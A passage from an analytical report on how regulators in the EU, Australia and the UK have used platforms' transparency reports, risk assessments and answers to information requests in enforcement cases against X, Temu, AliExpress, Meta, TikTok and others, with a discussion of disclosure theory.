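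Nineteen services published their first risk assessments and audits in late 2024. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* found few specific metrics in them and no new information on whether companies' safety measures worked. TikTok, for example, described a tool that lets teenagers and parents limit daily screen time. Neither the assessment nor the audit examined whether the tool worked, although documents from US lawsuits show that TikTok's teams expected such tools to do little. YouTube discussed whether its design could encourage addictive behaviour in children and listed its time limits, but also didn't describe their effect. Snap wrote seven pages on well-being, mostly about harmful content, and didn't consider that its Quick Add feature recommended adults to minors.

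Companies could often measure these effects with methods they already use. The institute recommends that they include user surveys and summary results from product experiments, in which some users get a new feature and others don't. If teenagers who received a screen-time reminder spent 93 minutes a day on an app and a comparable group without it spent 95, the reminder would have cut use by about 2%. An assessment could accurately list the reminder as a safety measure but omit this figure, which a regulator would need to judge the reminder's effect.

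The audits did little to fill this gap. Auditors normally test a company against criteria that somebody else has written, but the Commission's rules for DSA audits contained none for risk assessments. According to Sullivan, audited companies often defined what the law required of them, and the auditors agreed to those definitions and tested against them. EY's audit of Meta's voluntary figures had the same weakness. Most auditors, though not X's, also declined to give an opinion on risk duties that the Commission was already investigating, so the audits were least useful where a case was open.

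Comparing audit results between companies is risky too. Wikipedia was the only service to receive no negative conclusions, but its auditor wrote that the shortcomings in its safety measures might have justified a negative conclusion if audit practice had been established. The audits were better suited to the half-yearly transparency reports, for which the law lists the required figures. Several auditors recommended changes to make those reports complete and reliable.

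Outsiders have been a better source of information about risks than the companies or their auditors. In July 2026 the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, published its second annual report on systemic risks. The report found that outsiders consistently identified risks that the companies' own assessments had missed, according to *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026).

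### From a request for information to a fine

Only the Commission can enforce the duties on systemic risk. A case usually goes through these steps:

1. The Commission sends the company a request for information. It can also interview people and inspect the company's premises.
2. It opens formal proceedings and names the duties it suspects the company of breaching.
3. It issues preliminary findings. The company can examine the evidence and reply.
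4. It either accepts the company's commitments and makes them legally binding, or finds a breach and imposes a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.
5. After a finding of breach, the company submits an action plan. The Board has a month to give its opinion and the Commission another month to decide. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission can impose periodic penalty payments.

Most of the Commission's requests for information don't lead to proceedings. *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment* (Jóźwiak, 2025) counted more than 70 requests and 14 proceedings by November 2025. Amazon's marketplace has received three requests since 2023, but the Commission hasn't opened proceedings against it.

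The table draws mainly on the Commission's list and announcements up to 5 December 2026. The second column lists the documents the Commission cited when it opened the X case and, for the other companies, the formal requests and complaints that preceded their cases.

| Company and date of opening | Before the opening | Findings and evidence | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, December 2023 | Risk assessment, transparency report, reply to a request for information | Misleading paid checkmark, poor advertising repository, barriers to researchers | €120 million fine, December 2025; action plan accepted, July 2026; investigation of illegal content continues |
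| TikTok, February, April and December 2024 | Three requests before the first case | For its video feed: internal documents and data, about 20,000 videos, outside experts | Binding commitments, August 2024 and December 2025; four sets of preliminary findings since October 2025 |
| AliExpress, March 2024 | Two requests | Risk assessments for 2023 and 2024, replies to requests, third parties' information, Commission tests | Binding commitments, June 2025; €550 million fine, July 2026 |
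| Meta, April and May 2024 | Six requests before the first case | For scam advertisements: public evidence, internal responses, replies to requests, complaints passed on by three national authorities | Binding commitments on reporting and appeals, November 2026; preliminary findings on scams, December 2026 |
| Temu, October 2024 | Two requests; complaints by consumer groups | Risk assessments for 2024 and 2025, replies to requests, test purchases, customs data | €200 million fine, May 2026; action plan accepted, October 2026; new preliminary findings, November 2026 |
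| Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos, May 2025 | Two requests each, except XNXX | Case opened over the protection of minors | Preliminary findings listed for Pornhub, Stripchat and XNXX, March 2026 |
| Shein, February 2026 | Three requests | None yet | Open |
| Snapchat, March 2026 | Five requests | None yet | Open |
| Booking.com, October 2026 | Two requests | None yet | Open |

### X's transparency report and its fine

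The Commission cited X's transparency report when it opened its case against the company on 18 December 2023. The announcement, which the University of Almería's European documentation centre reproduces as *Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act*, lists X's risk assessment from September, its transparency report published on 3 November, and its answers to a request for information that partly concerned illegal content after Hamas' attacks on Israel. This is an official example of a transparency report contributing to the opening of a case, although the passage cites the whole report and no specific figure.

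X's risk assessment may have mattered more. Sullivan compared the published version with the Commission's stated concerns. X had concluded that the risks to elections and from terrorist content remained "high" even after its safety measures, which it described in a few short bullet points. The Commission also suspected that X had paid too little attention to regional and linguistic differences. The assessment included X's enforcement rates by EU language, but X blacked out that whole table in the public version. The transparency report did give the number of moderators for each language, and in May 2024 the Commission asked X about cuts to those numbers.

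But when the Commission fined X €120 million two years later, it did so over three other matters:

- *The paid checkmark.* X sold a blue badge that suggested it had checked an account's identity, when it had made no such check. According to Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, the Commission concluded that this deceived users and exposed them to impersonation and other scams. The breach lay in the difference between what the badge implied and what a buyer had to do to get one.
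- *The advertising repository.* Article 39 requires a searchable public archive of advertisements. The Commission found X's incomplete and hard to use. Goodwin's *EC Issues First Non-Compliance Fine Under the DSA*, a law firm's summary, notes that such an archive must include an advertisement's content and who paid for it. An official can search the archive and see whether those details are there.
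- *Access for researchers.* Article 40 lets qualifying researchers study a platform's public data. X's terms of service banned them from collecting it independently, and its formal application process added further obstacles. The ban was there for anyone to read in the terms.

None of these breaches depended on how much illegal content X had missed. Sullivan had noticed at the preliminary stage that the Commission seemed to prefer matters it could verify objectively over judgements about whether a company had done enough. Germany similarly fined Telegram under NetzDG for lacking a lawful complaint route.

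X's transparency report is most relevant to the other half of the case, on illegal content and information manipulation. The Commission still hasn't issued findings on that half, almost three years after opening the case. X submitted an action plan for the breaches the Commission did punish. The Board thought the plan partly insufficient, and the Commission accepted it in July 2026 after X clarified some points.

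### Test purchases on Temu

The case against Temu began with third parties buying and testing products. BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, filed complaints about the marketplace in May 2024, which helped trigger the Commission's investigation, according to *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026). BEUC later published tests in which toys sold on Temu contained up to 240 times the legal limit of phthalates, chemicals linked to reproductive harm.

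The Commission opened its own case that October and paid an independent organisation to shop on Temu as an ordinary customer. A very high percentage of the phone chargers it selected failed basic safety tests. Many baby toys contained too much of a restricted chemical or had detachable parts that could suffocate a child. Customs and market surveillance authorities had also found high rates of illegal products in the categories tested.

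In its decision of 28 May 2026, the Commission used this evidence to show that Temu's 2024 risk assessment was wrong, rather than to argue that Temu sold dangerous goods. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about online retail instead of examining its own service, and so had seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products. Temu had also failed to examine properly whether its recommendations and the influencers it paid to promote products spread illegal products further.

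Test purchases suit this purpose because a small sample can refute a claim that a risk is low. Suppose a marketplace says that only 1% of its chargers are dangerous, and testers buy 50 at random. If the claim were true, the chance of finding five or more dangerous ones would be about 1 in 7,000. A regulator therefore needs a far smaller sample to show that a company badly underestimated a risk than to measure the rate of a rare violation precisely.

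The tests can't show what share of products on Temu is illegal, because the testers concentrated on categories such as chargers and toys, where a defect can be dangerous. The Commission's announcement also gives no percentages. Temu called the fine disproportionate and objected that the decision concerned its first assessment and didn't reflect its current systems. That objection might justify a smaller fine, but it doesn't make the 2024 assessment accurate, and the Commission also considered an interim assessment from 2025.

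Temu's case remains open, although the Commission accepted its action plan on 26 October 2026. Three weeks later, the Commission issued new preliminary findings on Temu's safety measures. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, Temu's product checks and seller penalties were ineffective and its content moderation was weak. When the Commission imposed the May fine, it was also still investigating addictive design, the transparency of recommendations and researchers' access to data.

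### AliExpress's single metric

The Commission's decision against AliExpress in July 2026 came closest to treating a poor choice of metric as part of a breach. AliExpress had assessed its moderation with only one quantitative indicator, which the Commission found didn't adequately measure whether moderation stopped illegal products from appearing or reappearing in a similar form (CDE Almería, *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*, a translated copy of the announcement).

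The announcement doesn't name the indicator, but the share of flagged listings that a marketplace removes would have this defect. Suppose a seller lists an unsafe toy, the marketplace removes it after a complaint, and the seller lists it again with a new photograph. If this happens ten times, the marketplace has removed all ten flagged listings and scores 100%, even though customers could buy the toy for most of that time.

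The Commission's own tests contradicted AliExpress's favourable view of its moderation. Many illegal products stayed online for weeks after detection, and AliExpress recommended or advertised many of them to customers before removing them. Sellers got around product checks by listing goods in the wrong category, and some shops stayed active after AliExpress penalised them.

The Commission had asked X only about a fall in its total number of moderators. In the AliExpress decision, it compared the number of moderators with their workload and found that the company hadn't realistically considered the imbalance. A regulator could make the same comparison for a social network if it knew how many cases each moderator had to review, but the DSA's reporting template doesn't directly require that figure.

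The two marketplace fines show that the Commission can penalise vague risk assessments. The DSA requires a diligent assessment, so a weak one is itself a breach, and the Commission calls it a particularly serious one. A company therefore can't protect itself simply by leaving out numbers. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026) likewise concludes that platforms need "robust evidence and meaningful metrics" to show they have assessed their risks and acted on them.

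This reply works best for physical products. A laboratory can compare a toy with a legal chemical limit, but no comparable limit exists for a video feed's effect on a teenager's mood. In 2025, Jóźwiak described the AliExpress and Temu cases as the easier targets because EU consumer law makes the relevant right concrete. The Commission also had to run its own tests before it could show how wrong the companies' accounts were. AliExpress plans to appeal, according to *AliExpress hit with record EU fine* (Oelofse, 2026), so judges may have to decide how good an assessment must be when the Commission has given so little guidance.

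### Meta's scam advertisements

On 3 December 2026 the Commission applied the same two duties to scam advertising on Facebook and Instagram. It preliminarily found that Meta had neither properly assessed the risk nor taken effective measures against it. Its investigation showed that millions of deceptive advertisements had appeared billions of times in the EU.

According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta hadn't sufficiently assessed scammers' recurring tactics, such as AI-generated images of public figures who appear to have profited from an investment. It also hadn't introduced or adapted measures to detect fake accounts that post many scam advertisements, often automatically.

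The Commission based these findings on publicly available outside evidence, internal responses, Meta's replies to requests for information, and complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian authorities. The announcement doesn't list Meta's transparency reports among these sources. It also doesn't mention the leaked estimate of Meta's revenue from scam advertising, although the public evidence may include that estimate.

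Meta's yearly risk assessments provided evidence against the company. According to the Commission, Meta had identified the risk of scams, and the risk remained largely unchanged over its first four assessments. Together, the four assessments suggest that Meta knew of the danger and that its response wasn't working, whereas a single assessment could have shown only that it knew. Meta could reply that scammers became more active and that its measures kept the risk from growing. To support this, it would need to show how much worse the problem would have been without those measures, for example through experiments that gave only some users extra protection.

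The findings are also relevant to Meta's earlier defence that users were reporting fewer scam advertisements. The Commission found that Meta had failed to give users adequate tools for reporting them. Poor tools alone don't explain a fall in reports, though, because they may have been equally poor throughout. Meta can still contest all these findings, and the Commission hasn't yet decided whether to impose a fine.

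Three days earlier, the Commission had closed a different part of its investigation of Meta. Meta has four months to make it easier for Facebook and Instagram users to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. If the new reporting forms work, Meta's reports should show more notices in 2027, just as Facebook's NetzDG count rose after the German fine.

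### TikTok's video feed

The preliminary findings against TikTok on 6 November 2026 concern posts that moderation statistics leave out. The Commission alleged that TikTok's main video feed draws people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos about sadness, self-harm or body image. Investigators chose videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's rules, because they were examining the effect of repetition. TikTok would still have had this problem if it had removed rule-breaking videos with perfect precision and recall.

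Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that the investigators obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They also tested TikTok's safety tools, a step seldom taken in the first risk assessments. Refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. TikTok had named some of these risks in its own assessments but, in the Commission's view, hadn't analysed them properly or put suitable safeguards in place.

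One official said the testing didn't really need access to TikTok's exact algorithm. The Commission has kept its specific testing methods secret so that platforms can't adapt to them. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes the results harder for independent researchers to check. TikTok has the right to examine the evidence and challenge it.

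## Reports that answer the regulator's own questions: Australia and the United Kingdom

The European Commission built much of its evidence from companies' answers to formal requests, but most of those answers remain unpublished. Australia and the United Kingdom use the same kind of questioning for public reporting. The regulator writes questions for a named company, the company must answer, and the regulator can publish much of what it learns.

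### Australia's reporting notices

Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, a minister sets Basic Online Safety Expectations. Online services are expected to take reasonable steps to keep users safe, limit access to certain harmful material and handle complaints. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, can require a company to report on how far it has met the Expectations. According to eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations Regulatory Guidance* (2025), meeting them is not mandatory, but answering the Commissioner's questions is. A company therefore risks a fine for refusing to answer, but not for falling short of the Expectations.

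In February 2023, for example, eSafety sent Twitter a notice with 31 questions about child sexual abuse material. Most called for a yes, a no or a number, followed by an explanation.

eSafety sent its first notices in 2022 to Meta, WhatsApp, Apple, Microsoft, Skype, Snap and the video-chat site Omegle, as Public Spectrum reported. It published a summary of the answers that December. Apple and Microsoft told eSafety they did not proactively look for child abuse material stored in iCloud and OneDrive. Software for this has existed for years. It compares a digital fingerprint of each file with those of images investigators have already identified. Neither company used technology to detect live-streamed abuse in video calls on FaceTime, Skype or Teams.

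A standard transparency report would tend to hide this. Suppose two storage services each hold 10,000 known abuse images. One scans its files and reports 9,000 removals, while the other doesn't scan and reports 20, all after complaints. A reader who saw only these counts might think the second service held far fewer abuse images. The answers show which companies had decided not to scan, though they don't settle whether companies should scan people's stored files, to which there are serious privacy objections.

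The companies also told eSafety how quickly they responded to users' reports of child abuse. Snap's average was four minutes and Microsoft's was two days, or 19 days if a report needed a second review. The companies calculated these averages themselves, so small differences could reflect different methods, but a gap this large is hard to explain that way.

eSafety's questions to X about its staff had a comparison built in. X's first report under the EU's Digital Services Act came a year after Elon Musk bought the company, too late to show what had changed at the takeover. eSafety asked for figures from before and after. X's answers to a notice about online hate, which the regulator summarised in January 2024, showed that the number of engineers working on trust and safety had fallen from 279 to 55 by May 2023. The number of moderators X employed directly had fallen from 107 to 51. Its median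 response to reports of hateful posts had become 20% slower, and to reports of hateful direct messages 75% slower.

The halving of moderators applied to only a small part of X's moderation workforce. A few months later X told the EU that it had 2,294 moderators, which suggests that nearly all of them were contractors. The engineering figure is probably more worrying, because X later defended its cuts to moderators by pointing to automation, and engineers have to build and maintain the automated tools.

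### The penalty for X's missing answers

Twitter merged into Musk's X Corp on 15 March 2023, two weeks before its answers to the 31 questions were due. X submitted a report on time. eSafety sent X a list of the gaps on 6 April, and X filled them in on 5 May. When eSafety announced a fine that October, it said X had failed to tell it, among other things, how long the platform took to respond to reports of child sexual exploitation.

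The fine was A$610,500. According to CADE Project's *Australian Federal Court upholds online safety enforcement against X Corp*, eSafety alleged a breach for each day from 29 March to 5 May, which works out at A$16,500 a day for 37 days. X argued that it didn't have to comply with a notice addressed to Twitter, a company that no longer existed. The Federal Court rejected this argument in October 2024, and the Full Court dismissed X's appeal in July 2025.

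X then admitted the breach. The Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* (2026) records that X left five items blank although it could have answered them, and answered many others incompletely. On 21 May 2026 the court ordered X to pay the A$650,000 penalty both sides had agreed on, plus A$100,000 towards eSafety's costs.

The judge accepted a few points in X's favour, including that this was the first such notice to Twitter and took a lot of work to answer. He still thought the penalty should be near the maximum of A$687,500, so that it would not simply be a cost of doing business. It is doubtful that the A$650,000 penalty meets that test for a company of X's size, given that the court case ended more than three years after the answers were due.

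eSafety never had to prove that X had protected children badly, only that X hadn't answered. Even this could have been hard to prove. The law requires a company to answer only "to the extent that the person is capable of doing so," and the judge noted that the parties might have argued at length over what X was capable of if it hadn't admitted the breach.

The court also kept X's answers confidential, because they describe how X detects abuse material and offenders could use them to avoid detection. A company can give a regulator this kind of detail even though publishing it would be unsafe. The order doesn't stop officials from disclosing the information as part of their duties, so eSafety can still decide what the public needs to know.

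### How two wrong answers reached Ofcom

The UK regulator Ofcom had similar powers over video-sharing platforms under rules that the Online Safety Act has since replaced. Ofcom has fined two companies for giving it wrong information, and in both cases it learned of the error from the company.

In July 2023 Ofcom asked TikTok how many people used Family Pairing, which links a parent's account to a teenager's, and how TikTok measured whether it worked. TikTok answered in September with daily figures for three months. Ofcom's *Final Decision On the breach and penalty in respect of TikTok's compliance* (2024) sets out what happened next:

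- On 31 October Ofcom sent TikTok the information it planned to publish in a report on child safety and asked it to confirm that this was accurate.
- On 10 November a team at TikTok noticed anomalies in the system that produced the figures.
- On 13 November TikTok asked Ofcom to withhold the figures as confidential, and didn't mention any error.
- On 30 November Ofcom told TikTok that it still intended to publish them.
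- On 1 December TikTok told Ofcom that some of the data was wrong.

Ofcom had to cut the section from its report, which came out two weeks later. The staff who wrote on 13 November may not have known about the anomalies, since the team that found them didn't alert a second team until 18 November. But Ofcom expected TikTok to have procedures for passing on such a problem at once. It fined TikTok £1.875 million, after a 25% discount for settling, for the inaccurate data and the delay in disclosing it.

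The mistake had made TikTok look worse. The company described the original figures as "essentially an under-count" and said it had not meant to mislead anyone. Ofcom's request to confirm the figures may have led TikTok to check them, although the decision doesn't say so. TikTok didn't produce replacement figures until March 2024, and they covered February 2024 instead of the months Ofcom had asked about.

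Even correct figures would have been a poor guide to safety. TikTok told Ofcom that it judged Family Pairing's effectiveness mainly by how many people adopted it. A tool has to be used to protect anyone, but parents can switch on a control that makes no difference to what their children see. Ofcom's question about how TikTok measured effectiveness was useful even though the figures were wrong, because the answer showed how little TikTok was measuring.

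The second case concerned OnlyFans, a subscription site known for pornography. New users upload a selfie, and software estimates their age. Anyone whose estimate is above a "challenge age" can continue, and everyone else must prove their age in another way. The challenge age is higher than 18 because the software makes mistakes. Fenix, the company that runs OnlyFans, told Ofcom the challenge age was 23, but Ofcom (2025) found that it had been 20 since November 2021.

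Those three years could make a large difference. Suppose the software's age estimates for 17-year-olds are normally distributed, with a mean of 17 and a standard deviation of three years. About 16% of 17-year-olds would get past a challenge age of 20, but only about 2% would get past one of 23.

Fenix learned of the error from its technology provider on 4 January 2024 and told Ofcom 18 days later. By then Ofcom had published the wrong number, so it had to issue a correction. The regulator fined Fenix £1.05 million, after a 30% reduction for settling, and criticised the company for taking more than 16 months to discover the mistake.

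Ofcom caught neither of these errors itself, so nobody knows how many other wrong answers it has received. Punishing slow disclosure could discourage a company from looking for errors, because it can't be late in reporting one it never found. Ofcom partly deals with this by criticising companies that fail to check their answers. Verifying important answers at the source would be more reliable, since in the OnlyFans case the technology provider knew the true setting all along.

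Some companies don't answer at all. In September 2026, Ofcom fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring an information request (Ofcom, 2026). Ignoring the request didn't protect the company, because anyone visiting the site could see that it had no age checks. But if a breach is as hard to see from outside as OnlyFans' challenge age, a company could pay much less in fines by ignoring the request than by admitting the breach.

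### Transparency notices under the UK's Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 extends this approach to public transparency reports. Ofcom sends each company a notice that specifies what its report must contain, what format to use, and when to submit and publish it, according to Wiggin's *Transparency reporting*. The Act lists the possible subjects, which include how common illegal content is on a service and how many users are thought to have encountered it. Ofcom could therefore require a figure for prevalence and specify how to calculate it, whereas the EU's template lets each company choose how to measure exposure.

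Companies report every year on a core set of subjects and on themes that Ofcom selects (MLex's *Online platforms receive final guidance on UK transparency reports* (2025)). Ofcom must then write its own report, drawing conclusions from theirs (Ofcom's *Statement* (2025)). This gives the regulator a more direct reason to read the answers closely than any EU rule on half-yearly reports does.

The duty applies to the services on Ofcom's *Register of categorised services*, published in July 2026. The register has 39 entries, including Facebook, YouTube, Strava and Mumsnet. ChatGPT Search is also listed, so OpenAI will have to publish a report, although Ofcom says the duties cover only the search engine, not the whole chatbot.

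The first reports are due in 2027, and the wording of the first notices isn't yet public. In October 2026 Ofcom was still telling companies to prepare for them, according to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*.

X's separate arrangement with Ofcom suggests what company-specific reporting could look like. In May 2026 X agreed to an average review time of 24 hours for posts that users report as illegal hate or terrorist material, and to finish 85% of these reviews within 48 hours of the report (News4JAX's *UK media regulator says X promises to crack down* (2026)). It also agreed to send Ofcom performance data every quarter, and submitted the first report in October, according to Ofcom (2026).

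X has committed to numerical targets, so Ofcom can tell from the data whether X has met them. EU reports give a median response time but no target to compare it with. X could still meet its targets fairly easily while leaving some reports unread for days. For example, if it reviewed 85 of every 100 reports after one hour and the other 15 after six days, its average would be about 22 hours, and it would meet both targets. Like NetzDG's 24-hour rate, the targets also don't measure whether decisions are right.

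### Choosing the questions

Questions written for one company make it harder to compare that company with others. If Ofcom asks TikTok about parental controls and Pinterest about self-harm images, nobody can use the answers to rank the two. The core subjects should help, and MLex reports that Ofcom's final guidance added safeguards against misreading comparisons between services. Tailored questions are still worth some loss of comparability, since even under the EU's common template, companies' precision and recall figures don't seem truly comparable.

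It is harder for the regulator to know what to ask. In April 2026 Ofcom's *Transparency* (2026) invited campaigners, researchers and the public to suggest what companies should disclose, and gave them 15 days to reply. Outsiders can point to harms they have seen, but they can't ask for an internal study they don't know exists. Nobody outside Meta would have known in 2019 to ask what share of the accounts Instagram recommended to groomers belonged to teenagers. A regulator can partly solve this problem by asking a company what it measures internally and what it found, as Ofcom did when it asked TikTok how it judged Family Pairing.

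Companies also dispute what a regulator may ask. In March 2024, eSafety sent X a notice about terrorist material. X challenged it, disputing whether the Commissioner could ask questions at all and whether she could limit them to one kind of content. According to eSafety, the tribunal found that she can ask questions but must frame them by reference to the Expectations. In the UK, companies can object while a notice is still a draft. Deloitte's *Online Safety Act transparency* describes this as their only chance to contest the notice's scope and feasibility before it becomes binding. The draft stage should shorten disputes, but it also takes time. Ofcom sent TikTok draft questions about Family Pairing in June 2023, considered the company's comments, issued the final version five weeks later and then gave it more time to answer.

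## Which figures informed enforcement and which did not

Regulators in Germany, the EU, Australia and the UK have collected figures on almost every part of content moderation, but few of those figures have visibly been used in a case. The table shows the public evidence that each kind of figure was used, including in lawsuits by US states. A dash means there is no clear public example.

| Figure | Prompted a question | Cited to open a case | Evidence of a breach | Faulty report was itself a breach | Likely reason |
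|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators by language | X, 2024 | Perhaps X, 2023 (whole report cited) | – | Facebook, 2019, in part | Easy to compare with the previous report |
| User numbers | – | – | – | – | They decide which duties apply, not whether a platform meets them |
| Complaint counts | Probably Facebook, 2018 | Unclear | – | Facebook, 2019 | Facebook's own web pages exposed the gap |
| Removal counts | – | – | – | – | A rise can mean better or worse moderation |
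| Speed of response | – | – | – | X in Australia, in part | Few legal targets; some rates omit rejected complaints |
| Proactive rate | – | – | – | – | Leaves out everything the platform missed |
| Appeal reversals | – | – | – | – | Many wronged users never appeal |
| Accuracy figures, including prevalence | – | US states against Meta, 2023 (prevalence) | No ruling | – | No legal minimum; companies choose the test |
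| Individual decision records | – | – | – | – | Content is missing; some gaps may be lawful |
| Risk assessments | Probably X, 2024 | X, 2023 | AliExpress | Temu, AliExpress | The law requires diligence, and outside tests can contradict the company |
| Answers to direct questions | X in Australia | X, 2023 | Temu, AliExpress | X in Australia; TikTok and OnlyFans in the UK | The regulator picks the question and can fine a bad answer |

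Only risk assessments and answers to direct questions have an example in every column, and neither is a routine statistic. Removal counts appear in nearly every transparency report but have no example in any column.

### What the useful figures had in common

A figure helps an investigator if it is more likely to turn up when a platform is breaking the law than when it is complying:

*Strength of evidence* = probability of the figure if the platform broke its duty ÷ probability of the figure if it complied

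A figure is worthless if careful and careless platforms are equally likely to report it, which means a likelihood ratio of one. A doubling of removals is probably close to that, because either kind of platform can produce it. Test purchases can be far more informative. If 20% of a marketplace's chargers are dangerous, a tester who buys 50 will find at least five dangerous ones about 98% of the time. If only 1% are dangerous, as the marketplace claims, this happens about once in 7,000 attempts, so the ratio is above 6,000. X's staff cuts fall somewhere in between, since better software could also explain them, so they justify questions from a regulator but not a fine.

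More of the reported figures might inform enforcement if they used a stable unit, could be compared with a reference value, related to a legal duty, and were independently checked.

A stable unit of measurement seems to matter least to whether a figure informs enforcement. X's headcount mixed EU and non-EU work, but the Commission could still ask why it had fallen. The Facebook case in Germany centered on a disagreement between the company and the authorities about what counted as a complaint. Removals, by contrast, are fairly easy to count consistently within one platform.

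Regulators could compare most of the figures they used with another figure. The Commission had X's previous headcount, and anyone could compare Facebook's complaint total with Twitter's. But a comparison helps only if few explanations fit the difference, and readers learn little from comparing removals from one quarter to the next because many things could explain a change.

The figures were also relevant to specific duties, as X's headcount was to its duty to act against risks. Omitting a figure from a risk assessment can also count against a company. In its preliminary findings on TikTok's addictive design, quoted in datalawgy's *DSA tracker #7*, the Commission accused the company of disregarding important indicators of compulsive use, such as the time minors spend on the app.

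Independent checks mattered most for fines. The Commission could question X without one, but officials inspected Facebook's complaint form before fining the company, and testers shopped on Temu. The British fines against TikTok and OnlyFans are exceptions, because Ofcom had no check of its own and learned of the errors from the companies.

The EU's database of moderation decisions fits the pattern worst. The DSA requires platforms to file statements there for actions that follow notices from trusted flaggers, expert organisations that national regulators appoint to report illegal content. Trujillo and colleagues found that in the second half of 2025, YouTube reported 84 such actions but filed one statement, and Pinterest reported 362 but filed none. The actions are countable, the two counts can be compared, and the flaggers could check both against their own records. Yet there is no public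 sign of a case over such gaps, although researchers have described faulty filings since 2023. The Commission may simply have had more harmful conduct to pursue, such as the sale of unsafe baby toys.

The four properties explain these outcomes only after the fact, and about a dozen cases can't show which of them matters most.

### The theory of disclosure

Research on older disclosure laws suggests a further condition, that somebody needs the figure for a decision. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examines eight US disclosure systems in detail, from restaurant hygiene grades to factories' pollution reports. It describes a cycle in which an organisation publishes information, users change their choices because of it, and the organisation notices and changes its conduct. The information has to enter the routine decisions of both the users and the organisation, a condition that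 *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) calls "double-sided embeddedness."

Users use new information if it serves their goals, they can understand it, and it reaches them when and where they make decisions. Restaurants in Los Angeles County display a grade of A, B or C at the entrance, where diners decide whether to eat there. Revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses.

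Factories' pollution reports worked less well because they gave the weight of the chemicals released. Journalists widely mistook the weight for a ranking of health risks and used it to name the "worst" polluters, which encouraged companies to reduce the weight of their releases rather than the danger. Readers could easily make the same mistake with platforms' removal counts by treating them as a measure of harm.

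In mortgage lending, the closest parallel to platform reporting, disclosed data has more influence when someone has to make a decision that depends on it. US banks must disclose their loans by neighbourhood and by borrowers' race, gender and income. Few borrowers consult the data, but regulators and community groups do. Bank executives ordinarily give the data little attention, but they give it a great deal when they want to merge with another bank, because they must then show that they meet community lending requirements.

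Apart from user numbers, the DSA requires no such decision about the half-yearly figures. When a new moderation report comes out, no official has to approve it, reject it or reply to it. The report may also be hard to find. Participants in the 2025 workshop described by Verfassungsblog complained that the Commission's central page only linked to the companies' pages, and that some of the links didn't work. Ofcom's duty to write its own report about companies' reports is a modest improvement.

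The theory fits regulators imperfectly. Fung and his co-authors wrote mostly about people who choose among restaurants, foods or investments and have to rely on the information they are given. A regulator can demand more, so a figure too ambiguous for a consumer may still be a good starting point for an inquiry. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) also warns that governments should look for other tools when no agreed metrics exist or agencies lack the capacity to oversee disclosure. Companies only partly agree on metrics for content moderation, because they differ on which posts to test.

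### Uses that leave no public trace

Many of the European Commission's requests for information probably never became public. The Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) counts more than 80 requests in 2025, and the equivalent report for 2024 counted about 100, according to EUmonitor. Yet in November 2025 Jóźwiak put the total since 2023 at just over 70. Part of the gap may come from counting a batch of requests as one. If the unpublished requests cited transparency reports as often as the public ones, there would be one or two more like the request to X. The true number could be higher, since even a public announcement may omit what prompted the request.

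The Commission's count of its own cases is also unclear. It reported ten formal proceedings at the end of 2024 and four new ones in 2025, which makes 14, but its total for the end of 2025 is 19. It may have changed how it counts them, though it doesn't explain the discrepancy.

A figure's absence from a fining decision is stronger evidence that the regulator did not use it than its absence from a question, because the regulator has to give reasons for a fine. Even then, outsiders often see only a summary. Jóźwiak notes that the Commission sometimes publishes preliminary findings in full and sometimes only in a short press release. When the Commission refused a journalist's request for X's risk assessment, the EU's Ombudswoman found maladministration, because the Commission had presumed that such documents were secret instead of considering the request on its merits.

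Transparency reports might also improve companies' conduct without any enforcement case. Some US chemical companies cut toxic releases before the public or the press had reacted to their disclosures. Executives who had to sign the pollution reports said this made them focus on their companies' total emissions for the first time. But Fung and colleagues also describe "paper reductions," in which companies lowered their reported pollution by changing definitions or estimation methods.

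A platform embarrassed by its recall figure can catch more violations or test its software on easier posts. The other published figures would sometimes reveal a switch to easier posts. If Facebook later reported a recall of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.93, with precision unchanged at 0.96, about half of its test posts must have broken the rules, compared with at most about 1% now. Because the test would have changed, the higher recall would not prove that the software had improved.

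There is little evidence so far that publication alone improves moderation. X cut its staff further after its falling headcount became public, and several platforms kept making the same errors in the EU database for years after researchers exposed them. These examples can't rule out less visible improvements elsewhere, because nobody can observe how companies would have behaved without the reports.

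Outsiders may also bring findings from a report to a regulator who has not read it. Community groups and economists did this with US mortgage data, using it to document racial discrimination in lending. Regulators attended the 2025 workshop on DSA reports, so some officials have heard criticisms of the reports directly. In the Commission's largest cases, however, the outside evidence it has described was mainly product tests and complaints. Moderation statistics may also have reached the Commission through outsiders, but the public record contains no clear example.

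Some cases may also have stalled for political reasons. Jóźwiak points out that the Commission is a political body and that US officials were attacking the DSA during trade talks with the EU, so the lack of findings on illegal content at X may have little to do with the quality of X's figures. The Commission has since fined X over other matters and issued preliminary findings against Meta, which is evidence against a general freeze on cases involving American companies. But its two largest fines were against Chinese-owned marketplaces, where American pressure was less relevant.

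### The Commission's staff

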